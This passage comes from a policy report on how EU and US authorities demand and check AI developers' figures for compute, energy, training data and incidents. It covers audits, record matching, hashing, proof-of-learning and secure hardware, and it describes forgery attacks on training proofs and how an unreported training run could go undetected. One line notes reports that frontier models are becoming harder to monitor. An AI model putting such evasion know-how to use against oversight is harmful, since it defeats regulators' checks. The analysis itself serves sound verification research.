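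The Commission must first discover that the figure is false. Miotto's *European Commission imposes unprecedented fine for incomplete information in an antitrust investigation* describes how it caught Eurofield, a maker of synthetic turf. Officials compared the company's reply with documents they had seized in dawn raids, saw that the reply might be incomplete, and eventually imposed a fine of €172,000. Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act don't authorise dawn raids. The AI Office is also short of people to look for contradictions, since only 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

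### What the Commission asked for in 2026

The Commission sent its first information requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. They went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv about two sets of questions. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. She didn't name the developers, and said the Commission had left some out because it was already in close contact with them.

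The second set, on copyright, went to more than 30 companies. Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted developers that hadn't published a training data summary or hadn't answered its informal questions. Some summaries that were missing in early August, such as DeepSeek's, have since appeared. The requests may have prompted this, but the start of enforcement alone may have done so, and no public evidence shows which companies received a letter.

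By 9 October, the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about that summer's hacking incidents at the two companies, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). In November it asked how the companies had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices since the incidents. Uuk notes that it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

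Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has been fined. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), though news reports have called this an investigation. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings in December or January. They also suggested getting around the Act's research exemption by treating the hacks as failures to assess risk during internal research. Lawyers had already questioned whether the Act extends that far, so a fine would probably be challenged in court.

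None of the reported questions concerned training compute or energy. The Commission may have asked about them privately, since nobody has published a full request, but security and copyright were clearly its priorities. In an open letter to EU leaders in November, a group including the think tank The Future Society and the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. The group wants the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute, Uuk reports.

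### Investigations by the FTC and the states

American authorities have to work with laws that mostly weren't written for AI models. Each route is good at obtaining a different kind of record:

| Route | Example | Who sees the records | Most likely figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission | Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026 | Agency staff | Incidents |
| State attorney general | Meta and Character.AI in Texas, 2025 | The attorney general's staff | Incidents; compute, if a state law depends on it |
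| Court discovery | Copyright suits against Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI | The other side's lawyers and experts; the public sees what the judge unseals | Training data |
| Stock-market filing | Anthropic, 2026 | Everyone | Spending on compute |
| Whistleblower | OpenAI employees, 2024 | A regulator, sometimes the press | Any |

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It reportedly wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported that the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives later that month, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. The FTC hasn't announced a result.

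The FTC can't fine a company for ignoring a subpoena. It has to ask a federal court to order compliance, and the court can then punish a company that still refuses. Lying to federal investigators is a crime, which threatens an executive more personally than a fine on the company does.

A deception case needs a statement that could mislead customers, so the FTC has much less to investigate when a developer publishes no figure for energy per query than when it publishes a false one. But section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency order companies to answer questions for a study even if it doesn't suspect them of wrongdoing. In September 2025 it used this power to ask seven companies how they measure and monitor the harm their companion chatbots do to children. It could ask developers about compute or energy in the same way and publish the totals.

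State attorneys general have similar powers under their own consumer laws. In August 2025 Ken Paxton, the attorney general of Texas, sent formal demands for information to Meta and Character.AI about chatbots that he said might mislead children by posing as mental health tools.

California's attorney general may have the most direct way in the United States to get a developer's compute figure. Only the attorney general can sue under SB 53, whose main duties depend on training compute. If a developer released a powerful model without a transparency report, the attorney general could subpoena the records and calculate the compute. The penalty is small, at up to $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of revenue for a company large enough to face the law's heaviest duties. AB 2013 sets no penalty, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its general law against unfair competition.

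### What copyright suits have brought out

In an American lawsuit, each side must give the other the documents relevant to the dispute, a process called discovery. Lawyers usually receive sensitive records under a protective order, which forbids them to share the records or use them outside the lawsuit. The public sees a document only if someone files it in court and the judge refuses to seal it.

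Discovery has revealed far more about training data than any transparency law. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, authors obtained an internal memo saying Meta's AI team had approval to use LibGen, a library of pirated books, after raising the question with "MZ", apparently Mark Zuckerberg. Other messages showed that Meta had downloaded at least 81.7 terabytes of data through Anna's Archive, a site that links to such libraries. Meta asked to keep some of this material sealed, but Judge Vince Chhabria refused, finding that Meta wanted to avoid bad publicity rather than protect information competitors could use.

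Judge William Alsup's June 2025 ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic* disclosed that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books, and had later bought and scanned millions of printed ones. The $1.5 billion settlement produced a searchable list of about 480,000 works. An author could look up her own book, which neither the EU's form nor California's allows. The list shows which books were in the pirate libraries that Anthropic downloaded, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic trained a model on each of them.

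The training datasets have mostly stayed secret. When authors sued OpenAI, their experts had to inspect its data on a secured computer without internet access. In the related case brought by *The New York Times* and other publishers, the court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with users' identities removed. A random sample that large would contain about 2,000 examples of anything that happens in one conversation in 10,000, so it could be excellent for estimating incident rates. But the publishers' lawyers may use the conversations only for their case.

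Plaintiffs can also get only records relevant to their claims. A novelist who sues a company for copying her book has to prove the copying, which doesn't require records of how much electricity the company used afterwards. A settlement ends discovery, and a company with damaging records may settle partly for that reason.

### Stock-market filings and whistleblowers

A company that sells shares to the public must disclose whatever would matter to investors, such as its costs, main contracts and risks. Investors can sue over an important false statement in the offering documents even if the company didn't mean to mislead them. This makes the figures more reliable than those in a blog post, but no American rule requires the documents to include a model's FLOP count or energy use. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates these filings, adopted a rule on disclosing emissions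 in March 2024. It suspended the rule within weeks because of lawsuits and stopped defending it a year later.

Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026. The filing explains in detail who controls the company, as Fortune reported, but it doesn't seem to have settled how much compute Anthropic's models take. Five weeks later, outside estimators were still revising their guesses from Kaplan's statement about the 2026 Claude models, which they probably wouldn't have needed if the filing gave totals for each model. Anthropic hadn't published a carbon report by then either, according to Marketplace's *California attempts to track AI's carbon emissions* (2026).

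Suppliers' filings can be more informative. When the cloud company CoreWeave filed to go public in March 2025, it disclosed that it had more than 250,000 graphics chips and about 360 megawatts of active power, and that Microsoft had provided 62% of its 2024 revenue. An outsider could guess from this that Microsoft was using about 220 megawatts (62% of 360). The filing didn't show how much of that served OpenAI or how much went into training any one model.

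Employees can disclose facts that none of these documents contain, for example that a reported total leaves out a large training run. Without dawn raids, the AI Office's best chance of catching a false answer may be a report from an employee. The Office has opened a channel for such reports, as Mätzler notes, and the EU's general whistleblower protections have covered the AI Act since August 2026.

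In the United States, OpenAI employees complained to the SEC in July 2024 that the company's agreements discouraged them from going to regulators. According to *The Washington Post*, they said staff needed OpenAI's permission to disclose information to the authorities and had to give up any reward for doing so. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures.

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing employees who report violations or serious dangers, but it protects only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who schedules training jobs probably knows the compute total better than anyone on the safety team, but would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

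### Confidential and public disclosure

Most of these powers let officials or lawyers see records without making them public. Developers send documents to the AI Office through a confidential system called EU SEND. National authorities that need a model's documentation can ask the AI Office to request it for them, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The FTC may not publish trade secrets it obtains, and in court a protective order gives trade secrets much the same protection.

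Once the Commission opens proceedings, it can publish some of what it finds. Its July 2026 regulation lets it require a company to mark each business secret and justify the claim. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the information as public. It can also disclose a genuine secret if there is an overriding interest, after giving the company at least a week to object. This is much better than the blanket secrecy it imposed on data-centre figures, because somebody has to consider whether each document needs protection.

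Confidential disclosure is enough to check whether a model exceeds a compute threshold, but it doesn't help an author decide whether to sue or a hospital choose between two models. A legislature that wants authors and hospitals to have the figures has to require publication, and developers' strongest legal objections are to publication.

### Trade secrets and xAI's suit

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without paying for it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can count as property. Monsanto had given a regulator data about its pesticides. The Court found that publishing the data could be a taking if Monsanto had submitted it under a legal guarantee of confidentiality, but not if Monsanto had known the regulator might release it.

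Elon Musk's xAI relied on the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause when it sued California in December 2025 over AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of their training datasets. xAI argued that the law destroys the value of its datasets by requiring the company to reveal their contents to competitors. It also argued that the law compels speech in breach of the First Amendment and is too vague for a company to know what the summary must contain.

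California responds that a summary can be general enough to protect any real secret, and that people who use AI products have a legitimate interest in knowing what went into them. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law, finding that xAI had described its secrets too abstractly to show it was likely to win. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, and the law remains in force during the appeal.

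xAI's argument is probably strongest for older models. AB 2013 covers systems released since the start of 2022, but California enacted it only in September 2024. A developer that chose its data in 2023 had no warning that it would have to describe it, whereas one that launches a model now knows the conditions, as Monsanto did for its later data. Even a warning may not be enough, however. In 2002 another appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each brand of cigarettes, although nobody forced the tobacco companies to sell there.

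Developers have disclosed little so far, which helps California in court. OpenAI complied by listing a few broad kinds of data, which doesn't seem to have given away any secrets. If the state demanded the name of every dataset, the law would be far more useful to authors, but xAI would have a much better case against it.

### Free speech and the climate ruling

American courts usually let a state require businesses to publish "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what they sell, a standard from the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Zauderer*. They are much stricter if a law makes a company express an opinion. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit sided with the social media company X against a California law that required platforms to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. The court thought those reports would force X to take positions on controversial questions.

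By this reasoning, a FLOP count or a meter reading should be fairly safe. An assessment of whether a model might cause a catastrophe is closer to an opinion, so SB 53's published risk assessments look more vulnerable.

The Ninth Circuit's November 2026 ruling on California's climate-disclosure laws is the closest recent test for figures like these. The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups had challenged two laws, one on emissions and one on climate-related financial risks. They argued that the state was making companies speak about a politically controversial subject in order to shame them into changing. California replied that emissions are facts, that investors and customers use them, and that common rules help people spot misleading claims. A trial judge refused to suspend either law in August 2025. In November 2025, the Ninth Circuit suspended the financial-risk law while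 it considered the appeal, but let the emissions law proceed.

Hours before the first emissions reports were due, the court upheld the requirement that companies report their own emissions and those from the power they use. It rejected the requirement to report supply-chain emissions in 2027. The California Chamber of Commerce called the ruling a victory for business, and the state could still appeal to the Supreme Court, according to Marketplace.

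A court that accepts compulsory reporting of a company's power use should find it hard to object to compulsory reporting of training energy, at least when the developer owns the data centre. When the developer rents its servers, the electricity is usually on a supplier's bill, so a reporting duty looks more like the supply-chain reports the court rejected. A legislature could reduce the risk of rejection by asking for an estimate based on the developer's own chip-hours.

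A law's purpose may matter too. Mary Nichols, who used to run California's air quality regulator, told Marketplace she hoped publishing emissions would pressure companies into "cleaning up". That is a sensible reason for disclosure, but it is close to what the business groups complained about. A state that requires a compute total to find out which companies its law covers would have a purpose that is easier to defend.

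### Federal attempts to override state rules

Congress can override even a state law that survives these challenges. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. President Trump then tried to limit state regulation without Congress. In his December 2025 executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, he directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws the administration considers too burdensome.

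The order is aimed partly at reporting rules. It directed the Commerce Department to identify state laws that might force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting standard that would replace conflicting state ones. But an executive order can't repeal a state law. The Justice Department still has to persuade a judge to block one, so the Ninth Circuit's decisions on xAI and climate reporting will affect its chances. The order also hasn't stopped New York and Illinois from adopting their own laws.

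Supporters of a federal override argue that developers shouldn't have to follow fifty different sets of rules. They are partly right about definitions, since the same model can have different compute totals in California and the EU, and other states could add more. But a single federal standard would solve that problem only if it required developers to report the figures. If Congress cancelled the state laws without replacing them, it would reduce the conflicts by removing nearly all of developers' duties.

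The December order also asked for a bill that would leave some state powers alone, including those over data-centre infrastructure. Under such a bill, a state might lose its rules on training data and compute but keep the power to make data centres report their electricity and water use. Democrats have since won both houses of Congress, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to the *Financial Times* report that Uuk summarises. They take control in January 2027 and can then block a bill that would override state rules. To pass a federal reporting law, they would need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to overcome a veto.

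## Checking a reported figure without publishing the records

A developer that answers every request may still give a regulator a wrong figure, by mistake or on purpose. The chip logs, electricity bills and datasets that would reveal the error are usually trade secrets, so someone has to check the figure without publishing these records. Accountants already check companies' total energy use this way. Researchers have proposed methods that would let an inspector check a figure while seeing much less of the records, but most of these are still prototypes.

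| Method | Who sees the confidential records | Status in December 2026 | Figures it could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | The auditor | In use for company energy totals; early pilots for AI safety | All four |
| Matching with other parties' records | A regulator or auditor | In use for energy | Compute and energy; some incidents and data purchases |
| Cryptographic commitment | An inspector, who sees samples | In use for ordinary software; proposed for training records | Mainly data sources; protects logs of the other three |
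| Proof of training | Whoever repeats parts of the run | Prototype | Compute and data sources |
| Secure hardware | Nobody outside the developer | On sale, with small pilots; chips that keep a record of training are only a proposal | Compute and data sources |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Nobody outside the developer | Prototype | Data sources, for small fine-tuning runs |

### What an auditor confirms

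Auditors offer two levels of confidence. For "reasonable assurance", the level used in financial audits, the auditor gives an opinion that the figures are correct in all important respects. For "limited assurance", the auditor does less work and states only whether anything it noticed suggests the figures are wrong. The IAASB, which sets international auditing standards, describes limited assurance as substantially lower but still meaningful in its *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). At either level, leaving out important information counts as a misstatement.

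Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report* gives limited assurance for the 44,046,500 MWh of energy that Alphabet, Google's parent company, used in 2025. Alphabet calculated its electricity use from invoices, utility bills and meter readings, and estimated the rest from the floor area of its buildings. The accountants mostly analysed the numbers and questioned the people responsible for them, and found nothing that needed an important correction. But the total covers the whole company, including its offices. Google says nobody has independently verified its estimates of the energy used by a median Gemini prompt.

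An auditor also needs agreed criteria to check a figure against. Until the Commission sets a method for measuring a model's energy use, an auditor can confirm only that a developer followed its own method.

Audits of AI developers are at an earlier stage. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of audit and gives very rough costs. Testing one system for a few weeks to a few months might cost $300,000 to $600,000. The auditor would get several versions of the system, with and without its safety filters, and a little internal information, but would have to trust most of what the company said. For $1 million or more, an auditor could spend months there, with samples of training logs and records of how the company allocated its chips. Even this audit could miss a training run that the developer hadn't disclosed. To find one, the auditor would need continuous access for years, at several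 million dollars a year. The paper describes this as very difficult at present. Money isn't the main obstacle, since Anthropic's computing costs were nearly $10 billion in one quarter, by Josh You's estimate.

OpenAI has allowed something close to an audit of an incident. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated the Hugging Face hack using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. The credits were for a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. METR could still reach an honest conclusion, but an investigator that depends on a developer for its tools may not get them again if the developer dislikes the result.

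### Who pays the auditor

Illinois will be the first state to require annual audits of large frontier developers, starting in January 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). A developer that skips an audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The developer chooses and pays the auditor. An earlier text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, prohibits fees that depend on the audit's result and bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other. That text also lets the developer keep the records on its premises, restrict note-taking and redact trade secrets from the published report.

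The Illinois audit covers compliance with the state's own law, so the auditor could check compute and incidents but has no reason to check energy or training data. To confirm that a developer had published every transparency report it owed, the auditor would need to check the compute of the models without one.

The usual defence of letting companies pay their own auditors is that auditors have a reputation to lose. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after it had approved the energy company Enron's false accounts. The risk of collapse is a real deterrent, but Arthur Andersen's collapse came too late for the investors who had relied on those accounts. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that someone other than the developer pay for its more demanding audits. California instead plans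 to certify independent verifiers by 2028, and a separate law, AB 1405, bars anyone not on a state register from selling AI audits.

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed with the White House to hire auditors sooner, by 31 December 2026. The pledge is voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The companies' other commitments concern safety teams and controls, so these auditors may never look at a compute or energy figure.

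### Matching a figure with other parties' records

An auditor or regulator can compare a developer's figure with records that somebody else made for another purpose, such as billing. Suppose a developer reports that it trained a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP on H100 chips, in a building it has to itself. The electricity meter shows 20,000 MWh for the period of the run, and the building's PUE is 1.1. A regulator can calculate the most computing that this much electricity allows:

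Maximum compute = metered energy ÷ PUE × operations per joule

The metered energy is 7.2 × 10^13 joules, of which 6.5 × 10^13 reached the computers. An H100 performs up to 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second with 16-bit numbers and draws 700 watts, or 700 joules per second. That is 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule, so the run can't have taken more than about 9.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

This would support a claim that the model is below California's threshold of 10^26, but the true total could be 8 × 10^25 rather than 3 × 10^25. The limit is loose because it assumes that the chips ran at full speed and that the rest of each server used no electricity. It also depends on the number format and the hardware. With 8-bit numbers, the limit doubles to 1.8 × 10^26, which is above California's threshold. Newer chips perform more operations per joule, and any chip may be more efficient when it runs below its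 rated power. A careful regulator would therefore inspect the equipment and add a margin.

A cloud company's bill gives a slightly tighter limit. At 40% utilisation, the reported run would need about 21 million chip-hours. In that many chip-hours, H100s running at full speed could perform only 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, however much power the rest of the server used. A company-wide energy total is far too large to give a useful limit. At the H100's efficiency, Alphabet's 44 million MWh would allow more than 2 × 10^29 FLOP, over 2,000 times California's threshold.

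Chip sales records can help show whether a developer has declared all its hardware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that large AI and cloud companies declare which clusters they own and what they use them for. A manufacturer's sales records could then reveal a cluster missing from the list, although they wouldn't show what its owner used it for. They are also less useful for chips that a developer rents or buys second-hand.

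Matching a developer's figure against a supplier's records takes little work because the records already exist, but it works poorly if the supplier and the developer are the same company or have agreed to mislead the regulator. Google and xAI train on their own clusters, so no outside cloud company has billing records for that training, though an electricity supplier may have meter readings. The regulator also needs a way to get the supplier's records, but the Commission can send information requests under the AI Act only to the developer.

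The matching records for data and incidents are more scattered. A data supplier's invoice can confirm a purchase, and a hacked company's logs can confirm an attack, as Hugging Face's did, but neither gives a total.

### Fixing the records in advance

A developer can publish a cryptographic commitment to its records now so that others can check later that it hasn't rewritten them. The commitment is a short string that a hash function computes from a file of any size. Changing a single letter in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody has a practical way to find another file that produces the same one. The string reveals almost nothing about the file's contents.

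Software companies already use signed hashes to show that nobody has altered a program. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) applies the same tools to AI models. The developer signs a list of claims about its datasets, training code, settings, chip type, and start and end times, and links it to the hash of the finished model. A customer can then confirm that the claims belong to the exact file they downloaded.

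To check the claims themselves, an inspector chooses some records at random, and the developer shows that they match the fingerprint. If 1% of the records are false in a way the inspector can recognise, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. Rarer problems require larger samples. The pirated collection Books3 would make up about 0.2% of a dataset of 15 trillion tokens, so an inspector would need about 1,500 random passages for the same chance of seeing one from it.

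Hashing takes little computing power. Fifteen trillion tokens come to roughly 60 terabytes of text, which a machine that hashes a gigabyte per second could process in 17 hours. The AI Office could ask for a hash along with each documentation form with little burden on developers, and this would prevent them from changing their records undetected after an investigation began.

However, a commitment shows only that a record has not changed since the developer committed to it, and the record may already have been false then. If the developer removed Books3 from the list before hashing, every sample would match the fingerprint and none would come from Books3.

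### Repeating parts of a training run

An inspector can try to detect a false training record by repeating parts of the training. Jia and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). During training, the developer saves copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, at regular intervals and records which data it used between each checkpoint and the next. The inspector loads a checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next one and compares the resulting weights with the saved ones. Chips can round numbers slightly differently each time, so the weights only have to match within a set tolerance.

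The method is secure only if forging a record takes at least as much computing as training the model honestly. Jia and colleagues argued that this was true of attempts to work backwards from the finished model, but it wasn't true of every attack. A few months later, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) presented forgeries that took less computing than honest training.

In one of the 2021 attacks, the forger invents a long series of checkpoints that barely differ from each other and end at the stolen or finished model. The forger then alters the training data so that training on it hardly changes the weights. When the inspector repeats a step, the result is within the tolerance of the next invented checkpoint, and the forgery passes. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) couldn't get another of the 2021 attacks to work, but it found more forgeries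 that passed.

Later methods added checks on the whole record. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) looks for odd jumps in the model's loss and in how far the weights move between checkpoints, then reruns the training for a few suspicious segments. Its checks dealt with the attacks known at the time, but *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (2024) describes a wider range. A forger can fake the data or manipulate the training method, and can work forwards from the start of training or backwards from the finished model.

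Forged training records are a particular problem for anyone checking data sources. If a developer can produce two records that end at the same model, one with a pirated book and one without, an inspector can't tell from the records whether the model trained on the book. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) discusses this problem but finds that current forgeries don't reproduce the training closely enough to fool a strict inspector. A small error tolerance is therefore important, and it is easier to set if the inspector has the same type of chip as the developer.

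*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a more recent paper, describes a method designed to keep the weights hidden from the inspector. The method divides training into blocks, each covering some of the model's layers for some of the steps, and records hashes of the numbers that enter and leave each block. A program then recomputes selected blocks inside a sealed area of a processor. It checks the inputs against the hashes and the results against the record, and returns only a pass or a fail.

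Repeating even 1% of a 3 × 10^25 FLOP frontier run costs about $420,000, assuming 210,000 H100-hours at 40% utilisation and $2 an hour. The developer also has to store the checkpoints. In return, a regulator would get good evidence of both compute and training data, but the record doesn't include electricity use or incidents after release.

### Chips that vouch for a calculation

Nvidia's H100 already has some of the features needed for such a sealed area. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists keys built into each chip at the factory, a check at start-up that the chip's basic software is genuine, and a way to confirm this remotely. An inspector can use these features to check which software is running before sending it a confidential test.

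Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this on H100 chips, using software from the non-profit OpenMined. Anthropic could keep its model secret, and the institute could keep its tests secret. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, they have used it only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

Measuring a whole training run requires much more than confirming which program ran. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes chips that issue signed receipts for their work. With an extra processor in a tamper-proof case, they could count operations and record hashes of the training data. A regulator could add up the receipts to get total compute without seeing the model. This would probably be the best check on compute, but it would require new hardware in a very large number of servers.

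Secure hardware fails if someone extracts the keys or alters the chip, because the chip could then sign a false receipt. For the strictest audits, *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests taking apart a sample of chips to look for tampering.

### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of trusted chips. The developer expresses a calculation as a large set of equations and proves it knows numbers that satisfy them, without revealing the numbers. Anyone can check the proof in seconds or less, but producing it takes far more computing than the calculation.

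In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to its finished model, an auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves how well the model predicts it, without proving how the model was trained. Because the developer commits first, it can't adjust the model to suit the test. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) does prove training steps and links them to a committed dataset, but only for fine-tuning that adjusts a small set of added weights.

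| System | What it proves | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Kaizen (2024) | Full training of VGG-11, a small image model | About 15 minutes per training step |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Fine-tuning of a small set of added weights | 17 to 31 seconds per training step |
| Liang and colleagues | A finished model's score on chosen text | 41 to 59 seconds for 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters; 131 seconds for 13 billion |

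At Kaizen's speed, 100,000 training steps would take almost three years to prove. The fine-tuning system is practical for small jobs. At its faster speed, it would prove 10,000 steps in about two days, and a laptop can check the result in a fraction of a second. But if each step covers 2,048 tokens, proving 15 trillion tokens at that speed would take one machine about 3,900 years. Using more machines would take less time but the same total work. Pretraining also changes all the weights, which makes it much harder to prove.

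Liang and colleagues have handled the largest model, which has 13 billion parameters, about a thirtieth as many as Llama 3.1 405B. Their times are for passages of 512 tokens and cover the model's main operations rather than a complete proof. The score also doesn't depend on how the developer trained the model, so it can't confirm a compute total or a list of datasets.

Such a proof could still help an author who wants to test whether a closed model was trained on her book. The developer could prove how well the model predicts a page of the book without giving her access to the model's probabilities. She could then trust the score she uses in a membership inference test, but the test could still flag text that wasn't in the training data and miss text that was.

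### Why a missing record can stay hidden

Each of these methods starts from something the inspector knows about, such as a log, a building, a chip or a model. If a developer trains a second model on an undeclared cluster, the proof for the first model will still be valid. Even a complete proof of one run, from random starting weights to the finished model, doesn't cover what happened before that run. The developer could have trained another model on pirated books and used it to write the "synthetic data" in the log.

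To show that a run didn't happen, a developer has to account for all the time on all its chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* calls this compute accounting. If receipts for other work fill every hour, no time is left for a hidden run. But even a small gap could hide a large run. A cluster of 100,000 H100s has 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. If the receipts covered 200 million of them, the other 16 million would be enough for about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation, more than twice the EU's threshold. The inspector must also trust that the list of chips is complete, so sales records and whistleblowers would still be needed.

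Incidents are even harder to check, because they have no fixed total to account for. A developer that numbers and hashes its incident reports every day can't delete one later without leaving a gap in the sequence. But this doesn't reveal events that an employee decided weren't incidents and never reported.

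## How missing and wrong figures change decisions

Regulators, grid planners and customers often have to decide before anyone has checked a developer's figures, or without any figures at all. The effect on their decision depends on how the rules treat a missing figure and how close the best available estimate is to the point where the decision would change.

### What a rule can do with a blank

| Response to a blank | Example | What silence costs the developer |
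|---|---|---|
| Excuse it | The Code of Practice's "N/A" for training energy | Nothing |
| Accept an estimate | The Commission's guidelines on training compute, with a 30% margin | The work of making the estimate |
| Assign an unfavourable default | The EU's carbon border levy | A charge that is usually higher than the true figure would bring |
| Presume that the duty applies | A French bill on copyright and AI | The burden of proving otherwise |

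When reporting is voluntary, companies can leave out any figure without breaking a rule. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2024*, a bill that lapsed with that Congress, would have created a reporting system that companies could choose to join.

A reporting rule that accepts estimates works better, but it lets the developer choose the estimation method. Estimates of the energy used to train Llama 3.1 405B differ almost threefold depending on the method.

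A bill introduced in the French Senate in December 2025 would presume that a developer had used a protected work if some evidence made this plausible. The developer would then have to show that it hadn't. This rule suits disputes over training data, because the developer can search its own records and the author can't search them. It would be harsh on a developer that did nothing wrong but kept poor records, though it would also give developers a good reason to keep better ones.

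The AI Act's presumption of systemic risk doesn't help with blanks, because somebody has to know a model's training compute before it applies.

### When silence is bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that buyers should assume the worst about a seller who says nothing. Suppose five developers' models use 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 Wh for the same task. Customers know these figures but not which model each belongs to, so they assume the average, 3 Wh, for every model. The developers at 1 and 2 Wh gain by publishing their figures. The three unpublished figures now average 4 Wh, so the developer at 3 Wh publishes too. That raises the average to 4.5 Wh, and the developer at 4 Wh publishes. Customers can then work out that the last model uses 5 Wh.

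Few developers publish their energy use, so at least one of the argument's conditions must fail for AI. If all the conditions held, reporting laws would be unnecessary.

One condition is that everyone knows the developer has the figure. Suppose that half of all developers have never measured their energy use, and customers can't tell which half. Some models without a published figure will use an ordinary amount of energy, so the best guess for such a model is only about 3.4 Wh. A developer that knows its model uses 5 Wh can withhold the figure, and customers can't distinguish it from a developer that never measured. The Code's "N/A" makes this easier because it gives developers an accepted reason for not having a figure.

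Disclosure also works only if developers lose little by publishing and their figures are truthful. A developer whose figure is 3 Wh won't publish it if helping rivals would hurt the developer more than customers' response would benefit it, and customers gain little from figures they can't trust. Customers also have to notice when a figure is withheld. In laboratory experiments published in 2021, Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found that people assumed withheld numbers were better than they were.

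Finally, the argument only works if everyone agrees on which figures are bad. People roughly agree about energy and incidents, but not about compute. A large compute total may impress investors and also bring a model under SB 53, so a developer that doesn't report it could be hiding a high number or a low one. The argument is therefore a fairly good reason to be suspicious of a missing energy figure, but a poor guide to a missing compute figure.

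### Default values in the EU's carbon border levy

A default value can make withholding a figure expensive, even if customers don't notice that the figure is missing. Since January 2026 the EU has charged importers of goods such as steel, cement and aluminium for the emissions from making them. An importer can use either the factory's actual emissions, if an independent verifier has checked them, or a default value. The default is generally the average for that product in the exporting country plus a mark-up. For most goods, the mark-up that the Commission set in December 2025 is 10% in 2026, 20% in 2027 and 30% from 2028.

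If a country has three steel mills of equal size that emit 1.0, 2.3 and 2.7 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel, the average is 2.0. The default is 10% above that in 2026, at 2.2, and 30% above it in 2028, at 2.6.

| Mill's actual emissions | Cheaper choice in 2026 | Cheaper choice in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 tonnes | Report | Report |
| 2.3 tonnes | Use the default of 2.2 | Report |
| 2.7 tonnes | Use the default of 2.2 | Use the default of 2.6 |

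At a carbon price of €80, the cleanest mill's customers save €96 per tonne of steel in 2026 if the mill reports its emissions, before counting verification costs and the allowances that the EU is phasing out. The two mills that don't report emit an average of 2.5 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel, so the 2026 default undercharges them. The higher mark-up leads the middle mill to report, but the dirtiest one still gains slightly from not reporting. To remove that gain, the Commission would have to set the default at least as high as the dirtiest mill's emissions, which would badly overcharge a small, clean exporter that couldn't afford a verifier.

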